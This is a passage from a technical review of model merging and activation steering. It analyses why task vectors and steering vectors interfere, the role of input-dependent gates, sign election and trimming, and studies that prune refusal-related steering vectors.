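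Both methods may work because they avoid overcounting shared directions. If eight tasks share nearly the same direction at the same strength, a plain sum applies it at about eight times that strength. The orthogonalising step in TSV-Merge brings it back to about its original strength, and flattening also weakens it. Summing steering vectors with a positive cosine, such as those for a casual and an empathetic tone, could also overcount what they share.

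The evidence for language models is thinner. Marczak and colleagues tested only on images, and Hitit and colleagues found that merges based on singular vectors mostly brought no notable improvement to public language models. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) reports gains on tests of code, mathematics and multilingual knowledge. In five comparisons, treating common and unique directions separately raised the average score of TIES merges, measured relative to the specialist models, by 0.4 to 4.2 points. But in the comparison with the smallest gain, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 94.2% to 88.2%.

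### Whether a low cosine predicts a good merge

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, argue that task vectors should be orthogonal. They define the merging gap Gᵢ as the loss on task i with all the task vectors added, minus the loss with only task i's own vector added. For small changes to the weights,

Gᵢ ≈ Σⱼ λⱼ ∇Lᵢ(θ₀)·τⱼ

where the sum runs over the other tasks. Computing the gradient would require each task's data. They therefore replace it by kᵢτᵢ, where kᵢ is a negative number, on the grounds that fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient. This gives

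Gᵢ ≈ kᵢ Σⱼ λⱼ τᵢ·τⱼ

which is zero if all the task vectors are orthogonal.

The derivation shows that orthogonal task vectors do not interfere with each other, but not that orthogonality is best. Since kᵢ is negative, a positive dot product makes the gap negative, so the other task's vector lowers the loss on task i. The formula therefore predicts that similar task vectors help each other and that only opposed ones do harm. The approximation breaks down for larger steps, where two similar vectors can overshoot. For such steps, it also no longer shows that orthogonal vectors do not interfere.

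Their method trains one "redundant" vector and subtracts it from every task vector. The training lowers the average size of the cosines between the task vectors while keeping the redundant vector short. On the smallest CLIP model, this raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.1% to 75.2%, and on the largest from 84.5% to 87.5%. On eight language tasks, the merged model's score relative to the specialists rose from 70.9% to 74.5% for RoBERTa-Large but only from 67.8% to 68.3% for RoBERTa-Base. Subtracting the same vector from eight task vectors removes eight times that vector from their sum, so the gain may come from weakening what the tasks share rather than from changing the angles. This would fit the finding that the method beat task arithmetic only at coefficients above 0.2, where overshooting is more likely.

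Marczak and colleagues measured the cosine between each task vector and the merged vector, and found no clear correlation with how much of the specialist's improvement the merged model kept on that task. The amount kept did correlate, at 0.88, with the share of the task's weight change that lies within the strongest output directions of the merged change. Tasks with similar weight changes, such as those involving digits, had a high share and did well, while textures, cars and scenes had a lower share and did badly.

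Xiong and colleagues measured how changing the vectors affected the average, while Marczak and colleagues compared tasks within a single merge. The second result still counts against the idea that a task is safest when its vector is unlike all the others. It is also consistent with the sign of the formula Xiong and colleagues derived.

As matrices A and B show, a cosine can miss an overlap between directions. The dot product of two weight changes adds up the overlaps between all their parts, so reinforcement in one direction can offset cancellation in another and make the total zero. The cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 that McClendon measured between two language-model specialists therefore do not rule out a strong overlap between some of their directions. Two steering vectors at the same layer have only one direction each, so their cosine cannot miss an overlap in this way, but a single cosine computed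 over steering vectors at several layers could.

Stoica and colleagues give an example of two tiny networks with task vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the first number is the first layer's weight and the second number is the second layer's. The vectors are orthogonal because the two layers' contributions to the dot product, −1 and 1, cancel. But the vectors add up to (0, 2), and a network whose first weight is 0 gives the same output for every input. The example is a somewhat unfair test of merging, because the two networks classify the same numbers in opposite ways and no single network could match both.

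### Measuring drift in the model's outputs

Angles between weight changes don't account for the layer's inputs. A weight change has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all its input directions, so its harm depends on which activations reach the layer. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) subtracts a task's own vector from the merged vector and defines the remainder as the interference for that task. In a linear layer, multiplying this remainder by the input gives the unwanted shift in the output. This shift is a vector in the same space as the activations that steering changes.

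Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Interference (RI)*, measure the drift at the end of the network:

ξ = Σᵢ E[dist(hᵢ(f(x; θᵢ)), hᵢ(f(x; θ_merged)))]

Here f is the shared network, hᵢ is the output layer for task i, and the average E runs over inputs x from that task. The function "dist" measures how much the merged model's class probabilities differ from the specialist's. If ξ is 0, the merged model performs exactly as well as the specialists. It can also perform as well when ξ is above 0, because ξ includes changes that correct a specialist's mistakes. ξ includes dilution too, so adding a single specialist's vector at a third of its strength would raise ξ above 0 even with no other vectors present.

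To reduce ξ, Ramesh and colleagues briefly retrain each specialist before the merge. One part of the training loss preserves the specialist's predictions for its own task, and the other pulls its predictions for every other task back to those of the original model. For example, a specialist in dog breeds should classify cats as the original model would. The retraining runs for 2,500 steps on unlabelled ImageNet images and needs no data from the tasks.

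It improved existing merging methods, including TSV-Merge and isotropic merging, by up to 3.8% on sets of 8 to 20 image tasks, and by up to 2.3% on unfamiliar kinds of images. The researchers assumed no task data were available, so they ran every merging method at its recommended settings without tuning. They found that the retrained specialists were much less sensitive to those settings, so some of the gain may come from badly chosen coefficients doing less harm.

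### Using activations to repair a merge

Other methods use activations to decide how to merge. *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, 2025) runs a general set of texts through the model and uses the activations to identify essential weights, which then get priority in the merge. It reports benchmark gains of up to 40%, but this best case is a poor guide to the typical gain. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the merging coefficients based on how much information the models' activations share. Because both methods use activations to choose weights or coefficients, we can't tell from a better score alone how much interference they removed.

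Representation Surgery corrects a merged model's activations. In *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024), Yang and colleagues found that a merged model represents inputs differently from the specialist for the same task, across tasks, merging methods and architectures. They call this difference "representation bias" and reduce it after the merge. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Representation Surgery reached 80.9% on the smallest CLIP model and 89.0% on the largest, compared with 69.1% and 84.5% for task arithmetic. The comparison gives Representation Surgery an advantage because, unlike task arithmetic, it adapts to the test inputs.

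*SurgeryV2* (2024) extends the correction from the final representation to every layer. It also reports that the bias is largest for plain averaging, smaller for task arithmetic and smallest for AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients, and that accuracy improves in the same order. Accuracy is almost bound to improve as the bias shrinks, since a merged model whose final representations match the specialist's will give the same answers through the same output layer. The improvement after a correction is better evidence, because it shows that changing activations can undo some of the damage from merging weights.

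Steering researchers can measure drift in the same space without merging, but they need a different reference. In merging, the specialist for a task represents the desired result on that task's inputs, so any departure from it is suspect. But if a user combines a formality vector with a brevity vector, comparing the activations with those produced by the formality vector alone would count the brevity vector's intended effect as drift. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own inputs and output layer. For steering, the closest substitute is to measure each trait separately, for example with a judge's formality score that does not depend on length.

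## Theory: when a weight change acts like an added activation vector

A layer with weight matrix W turns its input x into Wx. If fine-tuning changes W to W + D, the output becomes

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

The fine-tuned layer produces the original output plus the vector Dx, as if someone had steered it with Dx. Unlike a steering vector, Dx depends on the input.

### A weight change as a gated vector

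The simplest weight change has rank one, D = uvᵀ, which gives

Dx = u(v · x)

The layer adds the fixed vector u, multiplied by the number v · x. This number acts as a gate that is large when the input x points along v, zero when x is at a right angle to v, and negative when x points the other way. A rank-16 LoRA update adds at most sixteen such vectors, each with its own gate. A steering vector corresponds to a gate with the same value for every input.

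Gates can prevent a conflict that steering would cause. Suppose two tasks change a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with

u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (−1, 1), v₂ = (0, 1)

| Input | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Merged weights add | Steering without gates adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With merged weights, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive the full vector for their own task. Steering adds u₁ + u₂ = (0, 1) to every input, so the first vector's effect on the first axis disappears. The input (1, 1) opens both gates, so the merged weights also add u₁ + u₂ and the same effect is lost. The gates therefore prevent this cancellation only to the extent that the tasks have different inputs.

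The cosine similarity between two rank-one weight changes combines the angle between their outputs with the angle between their gates:

cos(D₁, D₂) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂)

In the example, the outputs have a cosine of −0.71, but the gates are orthogonal, so the weight changes are also orthogonal. If the outputs had a cosine of −0.45 and the gates 0.1, the weight changes would have a cosine of −0.045, which would look harmless. A low cosine between task vectors is therefore poor evidence that their outputs would combine well as steering vectors.

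Training creates the gates by itself. For a training example with input xᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gᵢxᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with step size η thus gives

Dx = −η[g₁(x₁ · x) + g₂(x₂ · x) + …]

Each training input acts as a gate, so a task vector for traffic signs tends to change a layer's output most when the input resembles the traffic signs in the training set. The usual method of finding a steering vector averages over all tokens, which discards this dependence on the input.

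The part of a weight change that a steering vector can reproduce depends on how much the inputs vary. If x̄ is the average input, then

Dx = Dx̄ + D(x − x̄)

Dx̄ is a steering vector, and it approximates Dx with the smallest mean squared error of any fixed vector. D(x − x̄) is the part that no fixed vector can reproduce. It is small when each gate has nearly the same value on every input.

### Expanding a merged model in its coefficients

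A merge usually changes many layers, and their combined effect has no such simple formula. For small scaling coefficients s₁, …, sₙ, a Taylor expansion gives an approximation. Let h(x, s) be the activation at some layer of the merged model. Then

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + Σₖ sₖ ∂h/∂sₖ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼsₖ ∂²h/∂sⱼ∂sₖ + …

with all derivatives taken at s = 0. Each ∂h/∂sₖ is a vector with one entry per coordinate of the residual stream. To first order, then, the merge adds a weighted sum of steering vectors, one for each task.

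The second-order terms with j = k describe how one task vector's effect bends as its coefficient grows. Those with j ≠ k describe interactions between task vectors. With two task vectors, the non-additivity is

h(s₁, s₂) − h(s₁, 0) − h(0, s₂) + h(0, 0) ≈ s₁s₂ ∂²h/∂s₁∂s₂

Zhu and colleagues measured the same combination of four models in the logits. Halving both coefficients halves each vector's first-order effect but divides the interaction by four, so weak merges should be closer to additive.

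Weight changes can interact even in a linear network. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and two tasks each raise a different layer's weight to 1.5. For an input of 1, either change alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, so adding the two effects predicts an output of 2. The true output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, because the second layer also amplifies the first layer's change. Steering vectors in a linear network don't interact this way, even at different layers, because adding one vector doesn't change the weights that multiply the other.

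In a real transformer, steering vectors interact through the nonlinear parts of later layers, such as normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a steering vector of length 5 is added at a right angle to it. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the steering vector's contribution to 5/√125, or 0.447. If a second vector of length 5, orthogonal to both, is also added, the first vector's contribution shrinks to 5/√150, or 0.408. Orthogonal steering vectors can therefore weaken each other at the next normalisation, in this example by about 9%.

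### Two sources of error and their bounds

*First-Order Steering* uses the expansion to turn LoRA adapters into steering vectors. Since ∂h/∂sₖ still depends on the input, the method averages it over M sample activations:

aₖ = (1/M) Σₘ ∂h/∂sₖ(xₘ, 0)

This leaves two errors, one from dropping the higher-order terms and one from averaging over inputs. The paper bounds the remainder r(s) from the dropped terms by

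‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ ‖s‖² Σᵢ sup ‖Hᵢ‖

Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the activation's i-th coordinate with respect to the coefficients, and ‖Hᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The supremum (the smallest upper bound) is over the line segment from 0 to s.

For the averaging error, let J(x) be the matrix whose columns are the derivatives ∂h/∂sₖ for input x, and A the matrix whose columns are the averages aₖ. Then

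(1/M) Σₘ ‖J(xₘ) − A‖² ≤ L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two sample activations and Q is an upper limit on how fast J changes with the input.

The total error for one input is [J(x) − A]s + r(s). The first term shrinks in proportion to the coefficients, as the intended effect does, while the bound on the remainder r(s) shrinks with their square. Weaker steering therefore reduces the relative error from interactions, but not the relative error from missing gates.

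In the gate example, the remainder is exactly zero because a single linear layer has no second-order terms. Averaging over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the steering vectors (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), which still cancel on the first axis, but the mean squared averaging error is 0.75. The bound is 3, since L² = 2 and Q² = 3. The bound can be much looser in a real model because it combines the largest distance between activations with the fastest change anywhere in the region.

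The researchers use the bounds mainly as a guide to designing a better merge. Their method, HeRD-Merging, adds a correction to the weights. For two adapters, the weight change becomes

s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + s₁s₂ηR

where R is a trained low-rank matrix and η sets its strength. The correction vanishes when either coefficient is zero, so it leaves each adapter's separate effect alone and can offset their interaction. Translated into steering, it gives an extra vector that the user adds only when combining the two behaviours. With one correction for every combination of two or more behaviours, three behaviours need 4 corrections and ten need 1,013.

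The paper also proves that task arithmetic is the first-order term of any differentiable merging rule whose derivative with respect to each sₖ at zero is ΔWₖ. This result doesn't cover TIES. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number leaves the trimmed entries and elected signs unchanged and only changes the merged vector's length, so TIES differs from a plain sum by the same proportion however small the coefficients are. The expansion therefore gives no reason to expect the benefits of TIES to carry over to steering, and researchers have to test sign election on the steering vectors themselves.

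### Where fine-tuning and steering differ

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares the two operations inside one feed-forward block. In most current language models this block computes

GLU(h) = W_d[φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Changing the input by a small Δh alters the output through W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Small weight changes alter it in the same way, with (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h in those two places, and also add (ΔW_d)m, where m is the vector in square brackets. The paper concludes that the operations differ to first order only by (ΔW_d)m, which steering can supply after the block but not before it.

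This equivalence is weaker than it sounds. For the remaining terms to match, a single Δh must satisfy both

W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h

If the residual stream is 4,096 wide and the block's inner layer is 14,336 wide, these are 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so usually no exact solution exists. For any given input, a vector added after the block can always match the fine-tuned output, since it only has to equal the difference between the fine-tuned and original outputs. But that difference changes with the input, so each input generally needs a different vector.

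For this reason, most of the steering in the paper replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network, which restores the gates by reading the activation and computing what to add. The researchers recommend placing this network after the residual connection, where it can read the whole stream instead of only the feed-forward block's contribution. A fixed vector gives the same total whether it is added before or after the residual sum.

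Even with gates, the paper proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. Suppose a block computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and has a second output that is always 0. The first output is 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Fine-tuning the weights that multiply F can make the second output 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, because those weights act on F(x) alone. A linear adapter after the block acts only on the sum, so it can make the second output 2 and −1, or any multiple of that pair, but not 1 and 0. A fixed steering vector gives the same number for both inputs.

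The paper states that its equivalence is local and may fail when changes are large. Steering vectors often need to be large to have a visible effect, and the equivalence is least reliable at those sizes.

### Weight disentanglement

An older explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output is nearly linear in them. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested this on CLIP by replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. In this linearised network, the effects of task vectors on the output add exactly.

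| Sum of eight task vectors | Smallest CLIP | Relative to specialists | Largest CLIP | Relative to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Same vectors, linearised network | 57.1% | 81.9% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
| Vectors trained in the linearised network | 76.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

*Average accuracy, from* Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Each relative score compares the merged model with specialists of the same kind.*

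Using the same vectors in the linearised network lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points, so ordinary merges depend on nonlinear effects. However, the linearised networks have no interaction terms and still lost 6.5% to 18.1% of the specialists' accuracy. That loss must come from first-order effects. Either a task vector changes the output on other tasks' inputs, or the chosen coefficient is too small to give each task vector its full effect.

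The paper proposes that task arithmetic needs weight disentanglement instead of linearity. Suppose that each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ and that these sets do not overlap. A network is disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

and if the output is the same as the original model's for inputs outside all the sets. Each task vector then affects only its own task's inputs, like a rank-one change whose gate is closed to all others. The effect on those inputs can be as nonlinear as the network allows. The definition concerns independence and not accuracy, so a disentangled network may still perform a task badly.

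To measure departures from this ideal for two tasks, the researchers define the disentanglement error

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

where the average runs over inputs from task t, and "dist" is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Both models use the same coefficient for the task's own vector, so dilution does not add to the error, as it does in the drift measure of Ramesh and colleagues. In the smallest CLIP model, the error was low near the original weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

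Pre-training seems to be necessary for disentanglement. Copies of the smallest image model fine-tuned from the same random weights averaged 48.5% on their own tasks. Adding the sum of their task vectors to those weights gave a model that scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network, so a shared starting point is not enough for merging to work.

They also looked for the source of the separation in the linearised network. In that network, how much training on input x′ changes the output at input x depends on the dot product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). If this product is near zero for inputs from two different tasks, training on one task hardly affects the other. They broke this measure of similarity down into basic functions and examined the ones the network used for a satellite-image task. These functions were much stronger on satellite images than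 on photographs of cars, as disentanglement requires.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proves that one property of the network is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. Because that property is hard to enforce, the paper's method encourages orthogonality instead. However, orthogonality does not guarantee disentanglement. In the gate example, the weight changes are orthogonal but still cancel on the input (1, 1).

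### Several behaviours on the same input

Weight disentanglement requires each task to have its own separate inputs, so it cannot describe two steering vectors that should make the same email both formal and concise. For that email, the definition would require the output with both vectors to equal the output with the formality vector alone, and also the output with the conciseness vector alone. That is possible only if the two vectors have identical effects.

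When tasks have separate inputs, merging succeeds if each task vector doesn't change the model's output on the other tasks' inputs. If the tasks share inputs, both vectors have to affect the output, and success depends on whether they affect different aspects of it. Orthogonal task vectors can avoid interference through their gates in the first case or through their output directions in the second, but which of these is happening can't be determined from their cosine similarity. Steering vectors can avoid interference only by affecting different aspects of the output.

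Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, study conditions under which two behaviours can share an input. They combine the models' probabilities for the next token instead of their weights:

p_combined ∝ p₁p₂/p_base

Taking logarithms of this gives the additive prediction that Zhu and colleagues compared with their merged models. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is correct if each specialist differs from the base model only at its own positions in the text and the parts are independent. For example, if one model copies a string but replaces every A with B, and another replaces every C with D, the combined model makes both replacements.

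A related theorem covers skills that depend on what the model has already written, such as two trigonometric identities needed at different steps of a proof. It requires that at most one skill be active at any step. For linear models, the corresponding condition is that each weight change affects different output coordinates. Task arithmetic then gives the same result as combining the outputs.

Formality and brevity meet none of these conditions, because both can influence the choice of every word. Kumar and colleagues offer a more general theorem for such cases, with two writing styles as their example. The styles can affect the same positions in the text if some reversible change of variables turns the text into separate features for each style. But the theorem does not identify these features or show that they exist for a given model. The features must also be independent in the base model,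 so formality and length cannot themselves serve as the features if the model's formal answers tend to be longer.

Exact additivity in the logits does not guarantee that a combined model keeps both skills. Kumar and colleagues combined a mathematics and a coding specialist, both fine-tuned from Gemma 2 2B, using a rule that adds their changes in the logits. The combination scored 41.2 on school mathematics problems, compared with 50.2 for the mathematics specialist, and 30.5 on one coding test, compared with 24.4 for the coding specialist. The 9 points lost in mathematics are therefore interference that occurred even though the changes added exactly. Combining more than two specialists sharply reduced the quality of the text, partly because the models became unstable around the point where an answer should end.

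Merged weights may keep some advantage over steering vectors even when both behaviours apply to the same email, because gates can open and close from one token to the next. A formality update might act mainly on the greeting, and a brevity update mainly where a sentence could end. Steering vectors apply both changes at every token, so any cancellation between them occurs at every token.

### Sign election depends on the axes

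A small example shows how much the choice of axes can matter. Suppose two vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and someone merges them by the TIES rule without trimming. No signs conflict, so the result is (2, 1), the same as the sum. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, merge them, and rotate the result back:

| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First vector, rotated | 1.41 | 1.41 |
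| Second vector, rotated | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Elected sign | + | + |
| Merged | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Rotated back | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The second vector should add 1 along the second axis, but the merge subtracts 0.25. The rotation gave the two vectors opposite signs in the first coordinate, and the sign election discarded the second vector's entry there.

In high dimensions, such conflicts are common for almost any choice of axes. For two orthogonal vectors of equal length with normally distributed entries, sign election without trimming is expected to give a merged vector with a cosine of about 0.59 with each original, compared with 0.71 for their plain sum. If the two vectors have a cosine of −0.45 with each other, these values fall to about 0.41 for sign election and 0.52 for the sum.

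For two vectors of equal length, no merging rule can produce a higher average cosine with both than their plain sum. Sign election can therefore help steering only if individual coordinates have meaning that the angle doesn't capture, or if it improves the length of the result. Choosing a better coefficient would be a simpler way to improve the length.

Trimming also depends on the axes. The vector (2, 0) has one non-zero entry, but after the rotation it has two equal ones. If a vector has many normally distributed entries, the largest 20% by magnitude account for about 65% of its squared length, and the trimmed vector has a cosine of about 0.81 with the original. Trimming changes the direction less when a few entries account for most of the squared length, and whether they do depends on the axes.

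### Preferred axes in the residual stream

In theory, the residual stream has no such axes. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices, so if we rotate the whole stream and apply the matching rotation to each matrix, the model computes the same function in different coordinates. Normalisation that only divides by the stream's length does not prevent this, because a rotation leaves the length unchanged.

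If a user rotates the steering vectors along with the model, each vector has the same effect as before, and so does their sum. But sign election gives a different combined vector after the rotation, as in the example, so it can make two otherwise identical models behave differently.

Trained models nevertheless favour certain coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a large test batch. If the axes were arbitrary, the model's features would be spread over all coordinates, and such extreme values should be very rare.

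Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It should be 3 if the model's features point in random directions, but the measured values were far higher. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails are specific to the model's own axes.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. Switching to a normalisation that treats all axes alike did not remove them. Rotating that trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separated the stream's coordinates from those used inside the blocks. This model learned as well as the ordinary one, and the heavy tails appeared inside the blocks but not in the stream.

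They think the most likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. They did not confirm this by training with another algorithm. The models worked equally well without preferred axes in the stream, so these axes seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

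This gives sign election little support, because a few unusually large coordinates do not imply that the signs of the other thousand or more have separate meanings. The large coordinates could even cause problems if they also vary strongly between prompts. A steering vector computed from a difference of averages may then have large entries there that have little to do with its trait. Trimming would keep those entries, and their signs would usually be the ones elected. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, trimming to the largest 20% leaves 256 coordinates, and up to about a quarter of them could be outliers.

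Many weight coordinates also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Every matrix that reads from the residual stream uses the stream's axes for its inputs, and every matrix that writes to it uses them for its outputs. Inside a feed-forward block, the axes matter because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so a rotation would change the result. Inside an attention head, the model compares tokens by dot products between queries and keys, which stay the same if both are rotated together (some position encodings allow only certain rotations). TIES therefore elects signs in partly arbitrary axes even for weights, which may be why KnOTS could improve it by changing the axes.

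The (IA)³ vectors in Yadav and colleagues' borrowed-sign experiment are different because they multiply activations coordinate by coordinate, and rotating the axes would change that operation. Individual coordinates have no such role when someone adds a steering vector, so the large gain from correct signs in that experiment may not carry over to steering.

Researchers can check this by applying sign election to steering vectors both in the model's own axes and after several random rotations, scaling the combined vectors to the same length. If the results are equally good, the signs in the model's own axes are not responsible for any improvement.

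## Experiments on pruning and combining steering vectors

The theory gives little reason to expect TIES or DARE to work on steering vectors, but experiments could still prove it wrong. None of the closest experiments runs either method on steering vectors. Each tests one part of the merging methods by dropping coordinates from one vector, checking how stable a coordinate's sign is within one concept, or changing how several vectors combine.

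### How many coordinates a steering vector needs

Two studies removed entries from steering vectors that influence whether a chat model refuses a request. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) set a growing share of the entries to zero in vectors for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and measured how much of the effect remained. They compared dropping the smallest entries, as TIES does, with dropping entries at random and dropping those with the weakest gradient, where a small change least affects the model's output.

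The vectors kept most of their effect when up to about 40% of their entries were dropped at random, or up to about 80% when the smallest entries were dropped first. When gradients were used to choose which entries to drop, the limit rose to about 85% in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In the most extreme case, a Llama vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left lost about 5% of its effect on one test set. Cheng and colleagues computed the gradients on prompts from two of their three test sets, which favours this method, but the vectors also kept most of their effect on the third.

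Selecting by gradient therefore works better than selecting by size, though only slightly in Gemma. Gradient selection also uses information about the model's output, which TIES does not use.

The limits for the other two methods have a simpler explanation. In a vector with normally distributed entries, the largest 20% hold about 65% of the squared length, and a random 60% hold about 60%. Both methods therefore reach their limits when almost the same share of the squared length remains, a little under two thirds. The pruned vector's projection onto the original is that same share of the original's length, so pruning acts much like reducing the scaling coefficient to about 0.6 of its value. The effect may have survived because the original coefficient was larger than necessary. Testing the full vector at 0.6 of its strength would check this. The explanation does not cover selection by gradient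 in Llama, where so few coordinates remain that it must matter which ones they are.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) kept only the largest coordinates of the steering vector in each of four models. Keeping just enough coordinates to hold 95% of the vector's squared length took 51% to 54% of them and preserved 97% to 101% of the full vector's effect. Keeping about 10% of the coordinates preserved up to half of the effect. The researchers suggest that the smallest entries may add noise, which resembles the redundancy diagnosis in *TIES-Merging*, but so small a gain over the full vector is weak support for this.

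Their experiment also doesn't quite test trimming. The intervention measures how far an activation extends along the vector and subtracts that amount. According to their formula, the selection limits only which coordinates are used in the measurement, and the subtracted vector keeps all its entries.

Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal vectors line up with the model's own axes, but the share of coordinates does not support this. A vector with normally distributed entries needs about 55% of its coordinates to hold 95% of its squared length, and the refusal vectors are barely more concentrated. Their second piece of evidence is a rotation test, in which the effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2%. As they describe it, they rotated the vector but not the activations. A randomly rotated vector is nearly at a right angle to the original, so it would have little effect even with every coordinate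 in use. Testing the axes would require rotating the vector and the activations together, selecting coordinates, and rotating the result back.

### Why surviving trimming does not reduce conflict

Both studies pruned vectors for a single concept. They show that many entries are unnecessary when a vector is used alone, as Yadav and colleagues found for single task vectors. Trimming helps a combination only if the dropped entries also harm the other vector's effect more than they contribute to their own vector's effect.

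There is no reason to expect that trimming vectors by entry size will reduce the conflict between them relative to their effect. Suppose that two vectors of length 1 have normally distributed entries and a cosine of −0.45. Without trimming, their sum extends 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 units along the first vector. Keeping only the largest 20% of each vector's entries by magnitude reduces the first vector's contribution from 1 to 0.65. It reduces the second vector's contribution by the same factor, from −0.45 to −0.29, because the entries of the first vector are on average proportional to those of the second. The sum now extends 0.36 units, and the second vector still cancels 45% of the first one's effect, as it did before trimming.

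Selecting entries by gradient could work better. If formality depends on one set of coordinates and brevity on another, the brevity vector's entries in the first set disturb formality without making the text shorter. Keeping only the entries that influence brevity would remove this interference. This works only if different traits depend on different coordinates. Cheng and colleagues checked the overlap for three vectors computed in different ways for the same concept. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the coordinates selected by gradient overlapped more than expected by chance. Repeating the check with two concepts would show whether this kind of trimming has any conflict to remove.

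Random dropping is less promising. Cheng and colleagues describe dropping without DARE's rescaling step. With that step, dropping 90% of the entries and multiplying the rest by ten would make a steering vector about 3.2 times as long, with a cosine of only 0.32 to the original. The same happens to a task vector, but task vectors are usually small relative to the weights. Steering vectors are often long enough that tripling their length could push the activation outside its normal range. As in merging, random dropping would also leave the conflict between two vectors unchanged on average.

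### Signs that stay stable within one concept

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, steered text-to-music models with AUSteer, a rule based on signs that other researchers developed. AUSteer takes pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as fast versus slow tempo, and computes the difference in activations for each pair. It then gives each coordinate a score between −1 and 1, which is close to 1 if the difference is positive for nearly every pair, close to −1 if it is negative for nearly every pair, and closer to 0 if the pairs disagree.

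AUSteer keeps the coordinates with the largest scores in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The scores become the entries of the steering vector, so the size of the average difference no longer matters. For example, suppose the differences are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 20 in one coordinate, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in another. The first is then positive in about 60% of pairs and the second in about 98%. Trimming by size would keep the first coordinate, while AUSteer would score the second higher. This could help with the unusually large coordinates in the residual stream, if their values vary strongly between prompts.

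AUSteer therefore trims entries by reliability instead of size. Sign election in TIES compares signs across tasks, while AUSteer compares pairs that all concern the same concept. Suppose that every formality pair raises a coordinate and every brevity pair lowers it. The coordinate gets a score of 1 for formality and −1 for brevity, so AUSteer would keep it in both vectors and the conflict would remain. Sign election would discard one of the two entries. AUSteer could also drop a coordinate over which the two concepts don't conflict, because the pairs for one concept move it in different directions.

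The ten BERT models that Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task show that signs can be unstable even when no other task competes. For steering vectors, one could use the AUSteer score to distinguish such accidental signs from stable ones before a sign election and, for example, give unstable coordinates less weight in the vote. Both the election and the score would still depend on the choice of axes.

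### When summed vectors fail and when they work

According to Ghasemi and colleagues, the first systematic study of summing steering vectors was *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024). It found that simply adding the vectors for several behaviours was "largely unsuccessful".

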